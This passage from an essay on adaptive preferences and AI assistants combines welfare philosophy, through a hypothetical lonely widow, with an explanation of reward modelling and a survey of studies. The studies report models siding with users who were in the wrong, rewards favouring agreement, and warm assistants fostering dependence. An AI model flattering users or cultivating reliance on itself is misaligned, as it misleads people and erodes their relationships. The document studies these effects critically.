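*The Desire Machine* proposes instead that desires, like fears and beliefs, can fit their objects. Fear fits something that could harm you, and desire fits something worth wanting. The better a desire fits, the more its fulfillment counts toward how well your life goes. Suppose ten equally strong desires of yours are fulfilled before the operation, with an average fit of 0.8, for a total of 8. Afterwards thirty are fulfilled, but they include desires for injustice and for your own idleness, so the average fit is 0.2 and the total is 6. On this view, your life goes worse after the operation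 even though you get more of what you want.

This gives the critics much of what they wanted, since it accepts that some things are more worth wanting than others, whatever a person happens to want. But what is worth wanting can still vary between individuals, as dog food is worth wanting for a dog but not for its owner. Solitude might likewise suit one woman and not another, although someone would have to explain how to tell which women it suits.

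A determined preference theorist can accept that the operation is good for you and say that our intuitions about it are mistaken. That is hard to believe about someone who lies on the sofa approving of every war, but easier to believe about Mara. The slave and the overworked invalid in Sen's examples suffer blows, hunger and illness, which are bad on almost any theory and may be why their contentment is so disturbing. Mara is warm, fed and cheerful, and lacks only friends, so her case is harder for the critics than the ones they usually describe.

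### Is adaptation the problem?

The philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that if the usual examples of adaptive preferences are a problem, it can't be because they are adaptive. He takes no stand on whether they are a problem.

Suppose two women live alone, want no friends and send an assistant the same messages. One lost interest in people after they rebuffed her, the other after a small stroke, although her friends kept calling. If a friendless life is bad for the first woman, it is hard to see how it could be fine for the second. But nobody thinks that Nussbaum's would-be opera singers are worse off for having given up that ambition. Whether satisfying an adaptive preference benefits people seems to depend on what they are missing, which the history of their wishes doesn't settle.

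Dorsey's point makes it hard to discount Mara's wish just by showing where it came from. Her history is still useful. If she lost interest in people because they were unkind to her, kinder people might change her mind, which a doctor couldn't expect if the cause were a stroke. Her history also helps to show whether she means what she says. Both affect how much we can learn from her wish, but neither makes fulfilling it bad for her.

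Terlazzo thinks an adaptive preference can be bad for someone at one time and not at another. According to Terlazzo, once an experience has transformed a person, what she has adapted to may be better for her than the alternatives would now be. It can still be true that a different experience, which would have transformed her in another way, would have been better for her earlier self. Terlazzo argues that both claims hold on the most widely defended theories of welfare.

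For Mara, this means that the right advice in her first month in the town may be the wrong advice five years later. In the first month, she could either make friends or become content without them, and there may be strong reasons to prefer that she makes friends. After five years, she may have books, a garden and a routine that suits her, and a push towards the choir might only upset her. An assistant that did her no harm in the fifth year could still have harmed her in the first by making it easier for her to become someone who doesn't need the choir.

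Bruckner argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational and worth acting on. He starts from the presumption that preferences shaped by circumstances, like ordinary preferences, give us some reason to act, though other reasons can outweigh it. He distinguishes worthy from unworthy adaptive preferences by how the person herself sees them when she reflects. In a note to his reply to Colburn, he adds that she should consider both what she prefers and how she came to prefer it.

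If a friend pointed out to Mara that she stopped liking people after the book group, she might wince and wonder whether she had been unfair. Or she might say, "Yes, and I learned something from it." On Bruckner's account, the second answer would make it rational for her to continue as she is, so her wish shouldn't be dismissed merely because it came from disappointment.

It doesn't follow that carrying on is good for her. A person who aims very low to avoid frustration can endorse that aim on reflection because frustration is so unpleasant. Some philosophers would say that a gifted person who does this wastes her life. Bruckner resists that conclusion, but ruling it out requires assuming that a person's reflective approval determines what is good for her, which Sen and Nussbaum don't accept.

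### Losses that nobody can undo

Mara can't have her husband back. If she spent ten years laying a second place at the table, her friends would worry about her, and they would be relieved when she stopped. This seems to count against premise 3, because she has adapted to a deprivation and everyone thinks that is a good thing.

Mara is better off if she adapts to his death than if she doesn't, but she may still be worse off than when he was alive, and most widows would probably say they are. On the simple version of Heathwood's theory, the end of her longing takes her from minus 8 to zero, while her marriage had been worth plus 8. A critic of the theory can be just as glad as a defender that she has recovered. The emotions entry on Nussbaum's list includes being able to grieve for people we love, so a widow who took a pill and felt nothing would lack something on the list.

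It also matters what Mara has adapted to. Her husband is dead, but the neighbour, the walking group and her sister are still there. She gives up nothing she could have had if she only stops longing for him, but she gives up a good deal if she stops wanting anybody, which is the kind of overshooting Elster thought typical of sour grapes. It would be hard to tell from a late-night message whether she is recovering from grief or giving up on everyone.

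A climber who loses the use of her legs may stop wanting to climb, take up sailing, and say a few years later that her life is as good as it ever was. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues in *The Minority Body* (2016) that we shouldn't dismiss such reports from disabled people as adaptation, because that would assume their lives are worse than they think, which is the point in dispute. Someone who dismissed Mara's contentment because a solitary life must be bad for her would make the same mistake.

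Many losses are also less final than they look, because they depend on what other people do. A wheelchair user may miss her friend's party only because there are three steps and no ramp. People could still visit the man whose illness keeps him from dinner parties. If he trains himself to want no visitors, he will suffer less, but his neighbours will have an excuse not to visit.

### A weaker and a stronger claim

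Two claims about Mara are still open. The weaker is that her satisfaction is poor evidence of how well she is doing, and the stronger is that affiliation is good for her regardless of what she wants.

The weaker claim is easy to defend. Suppose 80 in 100 women who are faring well would prefer Reply A, which invites Mara back tomorrow, and 70 in 100 who are faring badly would too. Someone who gave Mara a 50% chance of faring well should raise it to about 53% on learning that she chose A. If the two figures were swapped, her choice would count slightly against her faring well. Nobody knows the real figures, but all four versions of Mara could easily choose A, so there is no reason to expect the figures to be far apart.

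Satisfaction and welfare can differ even on the preference theory, so this point doesn't require an objective list. According to Heathwood, a desire is fulfilled when the thing desired happens, whether or not the person knows about it or feels satisfied. If Mara wants her sister to think well of her, her welfare depends partly on what her sister thinks, which a pleasant evening with the assistant doesn't reveal. As Sen suggests, she may also have wishes she no longer voices because she sees no hope for them. A hedonist could similarly point out that enjoying this evening doesn't show how pleasant her life will be next spring.

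Sen gives another reason for caution in a small example about measuring living standards. Call what a person has in the first year X₁, what she has in the second year X₂, and the satisfaction she would get from each in the two years U₁ and U₂. Suppose that

U₁(X₂) > U₁(X₁) > U₂(X₂) > U₂(X₁).

She prefers X₂ to X₁ in both years, so by her own ranking she is better off in the second year, when she has X₂. But her satisfaction falls from U₁(X₁) in the first year to U₂(X₂) in the second. If X₁ is last year's assistant and X₂ is this year's, Mara could truthfully say the new one is better while getting less satisfaction from it than she used to get from the old one. A choice between two replies records only which one she ranks higher, so it would not reveal this drop.

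Careful questions and some knowledge of Mara's history could make the evidence better. If she has thought about it, knows that she could have friends, and still says year after year that she doesn't want any, then on the preference theory her word is very good evidence. The weaker claim, that a rating doesn't show she is doing well, is also no reason to conclude that she is doing badly.

The stronger claim would apply to Mara even after she had answered every question sincerely. The desire machine gives it some support by suggesting that a person can have all her desires fulfilled and still be missing something. But we would need a further argument to say that Mara is missing friendship in particular.

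Heathwood describes an old and strong reason to doubt that friendship benefits someone who doesn't want it. Many people find it hard to believe that something can be good for a person if she doesn't care about it and never will. Friendship may seem good for everybody because nearly everybody wants friends. Heathwood thinks that if we imagine a strange person with no interest in friendship, it is at least as plausible that friendship wouldn't benefit her as that it would. The Mara who has always liked solitude isn't even very strange. Anyone who insists that she would be better off with a friend she didn't want has to trust a general claim about the value of friendship over her own lack of interest in it.

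The claim is more plausible if it concerns capability, so that what benefits Mara is a real chance of friendship, which she is free to turn down. The solitary Mara already has this chance, because the neighbour has asked her to supper and would ask again. The newly arrived Mara doesn't have it yet. The Mara whom the book group excluded doesn't have it either, and saying she no longer cares doesn't change how the group would treat her. This seems the right way to distinguish the three cases, and it doesn't require anyone to judge whether Mara is sincere.

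A preference theorist can still ask what use a chance is to someone who will never take it. Part of the answer is that people change. Mara, at seventy, can't be sure what she will want at seventy-five, and by then her sister may have stopped writing. Keeping the chance now takes little effort, and it may be hard to get back if she loses it. This gives some reason to favour Reply B, which helps her answer her sister, even if she prefers A this evening. She would still be free not to send the message.

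## How ratings turn a wish into a training target

If Reply A wins more comparisons than Reply B, training on ratings will push the assistant towards A, however good the reasons for B are. One formula for this process turns people's choices into scores, and a second gives the behaviour that training on those scores would ideally produce.

### From choices to scores

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and links a choice between two replies to the difference in their scores:

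P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

P(A over B) is the probability that a rater picks reply A over reply B, and r(A) and r(B) are the scores the reward model gives the two replies to the same message. The logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, each reply has a 50% chance of being picked. If A scores 1 point more than B, raters should pick A about 73% of the time, and if it scores 2 points more, about 88%.

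Developers start from the choices and look for the scores that make those choices most likely. Suppose many raters compare the same two replies, and A wins a share P of the comparisons. The best-fitting gap is then

r(A) − r(B) = ln(P/(1 − P)),

where ln is the natural logarithm. If A wins three-quarters of the time, the gap is ln 3, or about 1.1. A real reward model also has to score replies that nobody has rated, so it won't match every pair exactly.

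Each prediction depends only on the gap between the two replies' scores, so adding 100 to both scores would not change it. Neither the scores nor the choices they are based on show whether raters loved both replies or thought both were poor.

### From scores to behaviour

Developers then train the assistant towards high-scoring replies. They usually add a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, because a reward model is an imperfect guide and an assistant trained too hard on its scores can end up exploiting its mistakes. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a standard result for the best compromise between score and penalty:

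π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Here y is any reply to a given message, and r(y) is its score. π_ref(y) is the probability that the assistant would have given that reply before this stage of training, and π*(y) is the probability afterwards. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results must be rescaled to make the probabilities of all the replies add up to 1. The exponential function, exp, grows very fast. The penalty's strength is set by β. A large β keeps the assistant close to where it started, and a small β lets the scores dominate. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the reciprocal of this number, so in their paper a larger β means harder optimisation.) Practical training methods only approximate this optimum.

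With just two replies, the formulas fit together neatly. Dividing the result for A by the result for B removes the need to rescale:

π*(A)/π*(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) × exp((r(A) − r(B))/β)

Since the gap in scores is ln(P/(1 − P)), the last factor equals the raters' odds, P/(1 − P), raised to the power 1/β. If the assistant starts out giving each reply half the time and β is 1, training makes it give A as often as raters chose it. If β is 0.1, training raises the raters' odds to the tenth power, so a slim majority among raters becomes a large majority of the assistant's replies.

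### An example with two groups of users

Suppose that isolated users choose A 85% of the time and everyone else chooses it 45% of the time. These figures are invented, as is the value of 0.1 for β. If isolated users give 20% of the ratings, A wins 0.2 × 0.85 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 53% of comparisons. The odds are 0.53/0.47, about 1.13, and raising them to the power 1/β, which is 10, gives about 3.3. An assistant that was equally likely to give either reply before training will now give everyone A about 77% of the time.

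| Share of ratings from isolated users | Comparisons that A wins | How often the trained assistant gives A |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45% | 12% |
| 12.5% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 53% | 77% |
| 50% | 65% | 99.8% |
| 100% | 85% | over 99.99% |

In the 20% case, the users who gave the other four-fifths of the ratings slightly prefer B, but they get A about three times in four. Without the isolated users' ratings, they would have got A about one time in eight. Isolated users may have this effect even if they are only a small part of the public. If each of them rates four times as often as anyone else, they supply a fifth of the ratings when they make up one in 17 users.

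The reward model's input does include the user's message, however, and isolated users may write differently from others. If the messages differ enough to distinguish the groups, the model can learn a separate gap for each. Other users will then get A about 12% of the time, which suits them better. But an assistant trained on a reward fitted to isolated users alone will give them B only about once in 34 million replies, even though they chose B in 15% of comparisons. If those choices came from particular people who always wanted help with their families, those people would almost never get it.

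The result also depends on how often the assistant gave A before training. If it did so only 5% of the time, a 53% majority would raise that to about 15%, though a 65% majority would still raise it to 96%. Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that, for any behaviour a reply either has or lacks, the change depends partly on how often the assistant already showed it, and that training can't amplify a behaviour the assistant never showed.

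They also show that strong optimisation can make a kind of reply more common even if it scores badly on average. Say that half of an assistant's replies invite the user back. Replies without an invitation all score 0.1. Among replies with an invitation, 99 in 100 score 0, perhaps because they sound needy, but 1 in 100 is so charming that it scores 1. With β at 1, training slightly reduces the share of replies with an invitation, from 50% to 48%. With β at 0.1, that share rises to about 99%, and nearly all of those replies are the charming kind. A developer who checked only the average scores would have expected invitations to become rarer.

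Shapira and colleagues study sycophancy, by which they mean agreeing with a user's false belief. In their experiments, reward models often scored agreement higher than correction, and the assistants' behaviour shifted in every set-up they tried. They propose lowering the scores of agreeing replies just enough that agreement doesn't become more common than it was before training. A developer could penalise invitations to return in the same way, though an invitation isn't mistaken the way a false belief is.

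### The missing reason

Neither formula has a term for why a rater chose A. The 85% in the example could be an average over four equal groups of isolated users, one for each version of Mara. Perhaps those who would gladly see friends choose A 90% of the time, those who gave up on people 95%, those who drifted away from their friends 80%, and those who have always liked solitude 75%. Or nearly all of them could be solitary by temperament. As long as the average is 85%, the reward model learns the same gap and the assistant behaves the same way.

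Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's ratings but that the reward model never receives. They imagine an assistant that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps students from poor families. The assistant therefore learns to mention the grant less, which slightly benefits most customers but does much more harm to the few who need the money.

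In that case the majority outvotes a minority with a greater need, while in the example with Mara's replies a minority decides the result for everyone. Both results come from pooling ratings in the same way. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with enough data, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks each reply by the average probability that it beats the others, which is equivalent to a well-known voting rule called the Borda count. Under their model of hidden context, a rater who barely prefers one reply counts as much as one who cares a great deal. If reply A slightly comforts a hundred people and reply B would save one person's last friendship, the ranking gives B no extra weight for saving the friendship.

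Their remedy is to estimate a range of possible scores for each reply instead of a single number. A wide range is a sign to developers that raters may disagree for some reason missing from the data. These ranges could reveal the split between isolated users and the rest, since the two groups choose A at very different rates. They would help much less in separating the four versions of Mara, who nearly all choose A.

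A choice may also reflect what the rater thinks the assistant can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) found that changing people's beliefs about an artificial agent's abilities also changed their preferences between its actions. Mara may want help with her sister's message but doubt that an assistant could get the tone right. She would then choose A, and training would make the help she wanted rarer.

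### Approval and regret

Sharma and colleagues provide the largest body of evidence on whether real ratings favour replies that are bad for people. They collected more than 500,000 interactions that Claude users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025, and had another AI model grade each conversation for three kinds of disempowerment potential. The first is that the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, for instance by agreeing that his neighbours are spying on him. The second is that a user might hand over moral judgements, for instance by asking whether her partner is a bad person and accepting the verdict. The third is that a user might hand over personal decisions and actions, for instance by sending a partner messages that the assistant wrote word for word.

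The above-average approval held for all three kinds and across topics. The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. Some users, for example, had sent a message that Claude drafted and then came back to say things like "it wasn't me". Approval fell well below average when people seemed to have acted against their own values or taken on judgements that weren't theirs, but it stayed above average when they had apparently come to believe something false.

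Part of the drop in approval comes from the method, because the signs of harm in those cases often included expressions of regret, and people who say they regret following advice are unlikely to give it a thumbs-up. The cases of people with false beliefs are more informative, because those people hadn't noticed anything wrong and so had no reason to rate the conversation poorly. Mara is in a similar position if her evenings with the assistant are slowly distancing her from her sister without her noticing.

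Sharma and colleagues point out that a thumbs-up applied to a whole conversation, and that nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different reply. Anthropic adds in its summary of the research that people who leave feedback may not be typical users, and that they probably rate conversations that went unusually well or badly. So the comparison doesn't show that the disempowering parts of a conversation caused the approval. People may have been grateful for help with something important.

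The approval figures also don't isolate anything like Reply A. The researchers graded emotional attachment to Claude separately, as something that makes disempowerment more likely, and they report approval only for the three kinds of distortion and their apparent effects. In the December 2025 conversations that showed moderate or severe reliance on Claude, about a quarter of users seemed to have no other support, because it was absent, estranged or rejected, while most seemed to have some support, with gaps. But the researchers don't compare these groups' ratings, so their data can't show whether isolated people approve more readily.

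Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) come closer to showing cause and effect in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, because they randomly assigned people to different replies. They first tested how readily 11 leading models take the user's side. On general questions about personal matters and other people, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 48% more often than human advisers did. The researchers also selected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, all of them cases where the forum had decided that the poster was. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases.

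The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a model that did one or the other. Across the experiments, people rated the endorsing replies about 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the live chats, people who talked to the endorsing model were 13% more inclined to return to it for similar questions. But they were also about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, and about 25% more convinced that they had been right.

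These results suggest one way ratings could weaken Mara's ties to her sister. The endorsing replies were much less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view. Reply A leaves out Mara's sister and accepts that Mara needs nobody else, while B gently implies that she might. If people like having their view of themselves confirmed, A has an advantage regardless of its warmth. In one experiment, varying the warmth of the replies separately made no significant difference to how highly people rated their quality.

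This carries over only partly. The researchers compared endorsement with criticism and had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from people disliking criticism, and B doesn't criticise Mara. The study also measured participants' intentions just after one exchange, not whether they later made peace with anyone.

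The participants were a general sample with an average age of 38, not people chosen for being lonely. None of the personal traits the researchers tested significantly changed how much people preferred endorsement. Deprivation is therefore not needed to explain why people reward an assistant for agreeing with them. Lonely people might still reward it more, or for different reasons, but this experiment wasn't designed to test that.

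Ratings of assistants don't compare an AI's reply with the same reply attributed to a person. The researchers also made this comparison, telling some participants that a reply came from another person and others that it came from an AI. Participants who thought a person had written it rated it higher and said they would be more likely to go back to that adviser.

### Liking a companion and doing well

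Disempowerment and a reluctance to apologise are only indirect signs of how well someone's life is going. An undergraduate thesis at Princeton, *Confiding in AI* (2026), compares preference with wellbeing more directly. It reanalyses 36,027 conversation turns from 52 people who used the companion app Replika in a 21-day randomised study by other researchers. How much people liked the interactions did not correlate with their wellbeing.

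The thesis sorts messages from users and the app into 44 categories and looks for those associated with each outcome. People who liked the app more tended to describe it as closer to them, but also to speak badly of themselves, express distress and return to the same negative thoughts. Mostly different signs of distress were associated with declines in self-esteem and social health, and with changes in loneliness. Training a model on these users' approval might therefore unintentionally make some kinds of unhappy conversation more common. But it is at least as likely that unhappy people were grateful for someone to talk to and would have been just as unhappy without the app.

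With 52 people, the study could also have missed a modest correlation in either direction. Even if the measured correlation were exactly zero, the true one could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.27 and 0.27. And with 44 categories, some will appear to correlate with an outcome by chance.

This result also doesn't directly measure the effect of training. The thesis tests whether people who like Replika more are doing better than those who like it less, while training compares replies to the same person. Mara might do better with the replies she prefers, even if people who enjoy assistants are on average no happier than people who don't. The reverse is also possible.

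If ratings and wellbeing were unrelated across replies, weakly optimising for ratings would leave average wellbeing roughly unchanged. Shapira and colleagues also show that under weak optimisation, the change in any measure is proportional to its covariance with the reward, meaning how much the two rise and fall together. Training would make Mara worse off in this way only if the replies she prefers were worse for her than the ones she rejects. If the correlation were zero, ratings would be useless as a guide to her welfare, which is less alarming.

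The thesis also tests one alternative to ratings. It checks 32 of Replika's replies, all from days on which a participant had disclosed a crisis, against OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. The check reliably caught bad replies to the crises, but it was inconsistent at catching them in the ordinary unhappy exchanges that led up to the crises, and it almost never flagged sycophancy. Mara's evenings would be hard to catch with rules like these, because nothing goes badly wrong on any one evening.

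### Real reward models and real assistants

Developers combine thumbs-up data with other judgements, such as those of paid raters told to reward honesty or avoid harm. To see which answers a reward model built in this way scores highly, Sharma and colleagues had an AI model write 3,600 conversations in which a user invites a disempowering answer, for instance by asking the assistant to make a decision. They kept the 360 that seemed most likely to produce such an answer and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each. They then used a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies to pick the best answer from larger and larger sets.

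This procedure, known as best-of-N sampling, is a simple way to optimise for a reward without retraining the assistant. The share of disempowering answers barely changed as the number of candidates grew. It should have risen if the reward model had favoured such answers, as users apparently did.

In one of the researchers' examples, a tired user who hasn't eaten and has a report due at five asks the assistant to "just decide for me". One reply orders the user to eat something at once, take a break and then work for 45 minutes. The other gives much the same advice but ends by asking what sounds doable. The reward model scored the first at 0.838 and the second at −0.139. If these scores work as in the Bradley–Terry formula, raters should prefer the first reply about 73% of the time. They may well be right, since a hungry person with a deadline may not need another question. The researchers'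 grader counted the first reply as supporting disempowerment, though they acknowledge that the grader was sometimes inconsistent.

The test is evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that the assistant learns to do whatever users approve of. Other judgements in the training data seem to have offset the effect of user approval, at least in these artificial conversations. But the reward model did not reliably discourage the behaviour users approve of either. The test covered beliefs, judgements and decisions, so it doesn't show how the model would have scored a reply inviting the user to come back tomorrow.

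Companies seldom publish the rewards they train on, so outsiders have tried to infer them from how the products behave. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the reward that would best explain observed behaviour. They analysed about 47,000 turns of conversation with GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika. An AI model sorted the users' messages into five types, such as distress about an outside event or about the user's own feelings, and the replies into seven, including advice, follow-up questions and expressions of care. The researchers then estimated how likely each system was to give each type of reply to each type of message.

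When users described inner distress, GPT-4.1 was more likely to offer advice than Replika, by 30 percentage points, or Character.AI, by 25. Replika mostly asked follow-up questions. Character.AI had no dominant response, probably because the data mixed many user-created characters. The chats came from somewhat different situations, since users of the two companion apps donated past chats, while people talked to GPT-4.1 for a study.

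In that study, 110 people talked to GPT-4.1 once a week for four weeks. The chance that it would answer inner distress with a follow-up question fell by about 8 percentage points a week, while the chance that it would set a boundary, push back or refer the person elsewhere rose by about 4. Most of that increase came from setting limits or referring people to other sources of help, and very little came from challenging what they said. These changes are hard to reconcile with the idea that GPT-4.1's training simply rewarded keeping people in conversation, but they aren't evidence that it was helping people find company.

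Chu and colleagues say that their method can't recover what a company trained its system to do. The formula for the trained assistant shows part of the reason. Suppose an outsider observes that an assistant gives Reply A 77% of the time. It may have started at 50% and learned from a slim majority of ratings, as in the example. Or it may have given A 77% of the time before training, and the ratings were evenly split. Nobody can work out r from the behaviour without knowing π_ref and β. A deployed product also follows written instructions and has safety filters, which could also explain its behaviour.

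The researchers also compared users with one another, though they treat these comparisons as exploratory. They combined scores for loneliness, depression and anxiety into a single measure of psychological risk. GPT-4.1 was 27 percentage points less likely to ask high-risk users follow-up questions about distress from outside events, while Replika was 26 points more likely to ask them about inner distress. Even if both differences are real, they can't be attributed to loneliness, because the measure also includes depression and anxiety. A system might be responding to signs of depression in what people write, for example.

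To find out whether isolation itself makes people favour replies like A, researchers would have to change how much company people have, which none of these studies did. They could offer regular visits to a random half of a group of isolated users, then ask everyone to choose between pairs of replies like Mara's. In the invented example, isolated users chose A 85% of the time and other people chose it 45% of the time. Among users who received visits, the rate should fall towards 45% if a lack of company explained that gap, but stay near 85% if temperament did. A trial of a few weeks might be too short, though, for people like the Mara who gave up on company.

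## How using an assistant changes what people want

The formulas for training on ratings treat people's choices as fixed and adjust the assistant to fit them. But using an assistant can also change what people choose. If Mara talks to one every evening from January to June, her standards for judging its replies may change. Two month-long trials have measured such changes, one in how people felt about the AI they were talking to and the other in whom they wanted to talk to about personal matters.

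### A month with a warm or a cool assistant

Kirk and colleagues wanted to vary how relationship-seeking an assistant was without changing its other abilities. Written instructions such as "be warm" are unreliable for this, because a user can ask for a different manner halfway through. The researchers used a steering vector, a list of numbers that they added to a model's internal activity as it processed a conversation. They trained the vector on about 16,000 pairs of replies, one seeking a relationship and the other avoiding it. Adding the vector made the model friendlier and more personal, and subtracting it made the model more formal and distant. A multiplier, λ, set the strength. When simulated users asked for a change of manner, even strongly steered models moved by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, while models given written instructions moved by about four points.

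For the main trial, the researchers ran Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, at five values of λ from −1 to +1, where 0 left the model unchanged. They randomly assigned each of the 2,028 UK adults from their survey to one of the five versions and asked them to talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half the participants, also chosen at random, discussed their health, work or relationships, and the other half debated government policy. A separate group of 1,506 people from the same pool had a single session and answered questions again a month later. The researchers did not randomise people between the two studies, so comparisons between one session and twenty are weaker evidence than comparisons within the month-long trial.

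The warm versions of the AI had a positive λ and the cool versions a negative λ. After each conversation, participants rated the AI from 0 to 100. They rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cool ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points a session, while ratings of the cool ones rose by 0.19. So slightly more than half of the narrowing came from people growing to like the cool versions, and the rest came from their tiring of the warm ones. Participants never found the warm versions noticeably more helpful.

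Developers typically collect ratings on single interactions, when a warm manner is most appealing. A developer who compared these versions in the first session would have measured an advantage for warmth nearly three times as large as the one a month later. This error matters because optimisation can turn a small lead in ratings into a large change in behaviour. The warm versions were still ahead in the last session, so later ratings would also have favoured them. At the same pace, the gap would have closed after about eleven more sessions, but the trial ended too soon to test this.

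People found Llama most engaging at a moderate level of warmth (λ = 0.5) and less engaging at an extreme level (λ = 1). The median model released in 2025 behaved like Llama at about λ = 0.28, so making a typical assistant somewhat warmer could still make it more appealing.

### Wanting an assistant more while liking it less

Liking is the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting is the drive to seek it again. They usually go together, but a gambler can feel driven to return to a machine that no longer gives much pleasure. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by ratings of how engaging and likeable the AI was. They measured wanting by what they call separation distress, asking people each week how much they agreed that they felt sad that the week's conversations had finished.

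This distress was about 6 points higher with warm versions than with cool ones. It rose by about 2 points a week on average across all versions, and somewhat faster with the warm ones. Meanwhile, people's sense that the AI understood them fell by 1.7 points a week. At the end of the month, users of warm versions also rated themselves about 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future, after adjustment for their answers at the start. Talking about personal matters instead of politics raised this rating by 7.5 points. In the single-session group, neither warmth nor subject had a clear effect on the rating a month later.

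The researchers then told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye, which took extra time for no extra pay. In the month-long trial, 44% accepted, and the odds of accepting were about twice those in the single-session group. But people said goodbye to warm and cool versions at similar rates on average, partly because many said goodbye to the coldest one. The goodbyes are therefore better evidence for an effect of repeated contact than for one of warmth.

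Averages can hide opposite responses, so the researchers also estimated a trend for each participant. About 45% came to like and want the AI more, and 18% came to like and want it less. Another 14% liked it more without wanting it more. The remaining 23% wanted it more but liked it less, which the researchers regard as a sign of developing dependency.

Warmth made this last pattern more common. Roughly 25% of people who used a warm version showed it, compared with 21% of those who used a cool one. The "number needed to harm" was 23, meaning that for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cool one, one more showed the pattern. The number was 11 when people who discussed personal matters with a warm version were compared with people who discussed politics with a cool one.

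"Harm" may be too strong a word. The classification used the direction of each trend, not its size, so someone whose liking fell slightly while her sadness rose slightly would count. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose access, and people can be sad that a pleasant routine is ending without being dependent on it. The researchers also paid people to take part, so daily attendance is weak evidence of how much anyone wanted to come back. About a fifth of the people with cool versions showed the pattern too, so warmth can't be its only cause.

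Having a warm version instead of a cool one made no discernible difference to participants' emotional or social health. The researchers scored both by combining standard questionnaires on depression and anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social contact, which participants answered before and after the month. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, plus or minus 0.05 standard deviations, so any effect would be very small. Warm versions improved people's mood just after a conversation by about 2.5 points more than cool ones did, but this advantage also shrank over the month.

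People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations) than people who debated policy. They were doing about as well as people who had discussed personal matters only once, while the policy group was doing better than people who had debated policy only once. If this unrandomised comparison with single-session users is sound, discussing personal matters did no harm but didn't bring the benefit that debating policy did. These averages for the general public don't settle whether an assistant's company relieves loneliness in people who have little other company.

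Because liking and wanting can diverge, it matters which data a developer trains on. Suppose Mara belongs to the 23%. Her ratings would slowly fall, even as she felt sadder each Friday that the week's conversations were over. A company that trained on her ratings would eventually see some sign that she was enjoying the assistant's warmth less. If it trained on how often she came back, it might conclude the opposite.

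### Whom people choose to talk to

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the other trial, run by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. Participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They were randomly assigned to get daily prompts on personal subjects, such as what they were most grateful for, to get impersonal prompts, such as how historical events shaped modern technology, or to choose their own topics. The analysis covered 981 people, who spent an average of just over five minutes a day on the task.

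Fang and colleagues focused on loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and compulsive use. Participants in the trial also answered a question about whom they would choose for various kinds of conversation. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers for "venting/talking about personal issues". Participants could pick a chatbot, a human online, a human in person, or no preference, and could pick more than one.

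| Daily topic | Chose a human, before and after | Chose AI, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 82.6% → 72.3% | 31.6% → 43.2% |
| Participant's own choice | 80.5% → 75.1% | 24.9% → 34.4% |
| Non-personal | 83.1% → 81.6% | 20.2% → 19.0% |

After a month of personal conversations, the share of people who preferred human support had fallen by 10.3 percentage points, and the share who preferred AI had risen by 11.6. In an earlier essay, Shi and colleagues give these changes as 10.3% and 11.6%, which readers could mistake for relative changes. In relative terms, the share choosing a human fell by about an eighth and the share choosing AI rose by more than a third. Far more people still chose a human than AI at the end of the month.

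The non-personal group makes this result fairly persuasive. Its members opened the same app every day for the same month, and their preferences hardly changed, so neither the season nor the routine of using ChatGPT explains the shift. The lack of a group that went without AI weakens the trial's finding that participants overall became slightly less lonely and spent slightly less time with people, but it matters less for comparing the three topics. By chance, the personal group was keener on AI from the start. Shi and colleagues adjusted for this and still found larger shifts in that group, both towards AI and away from humans. Among people who chose their own topics, only the shift towards AI was clearly larger than in the non-personal group.

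The figures have two limitations. The researchers enrolled 2,539 people and dropped those who missed too many tasks or surveys, so the results describe people who were willing to keep talking to a chatbot for a month. The preferences were also only answers on a form, and nobody checked whether people who stopped choosing a human also stopped calling their friends.

### Learning, adaptation or habit

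The participants may have learned that AI support was better than they expected. If so, their new preference is better informed than the old one. They may instead have adapted to a lack of company. Or the product may have formed a habit, so that they wanted to keep confiding in ChatGPT because they had done so every day for a month, in which case the new preference is an induced preference.

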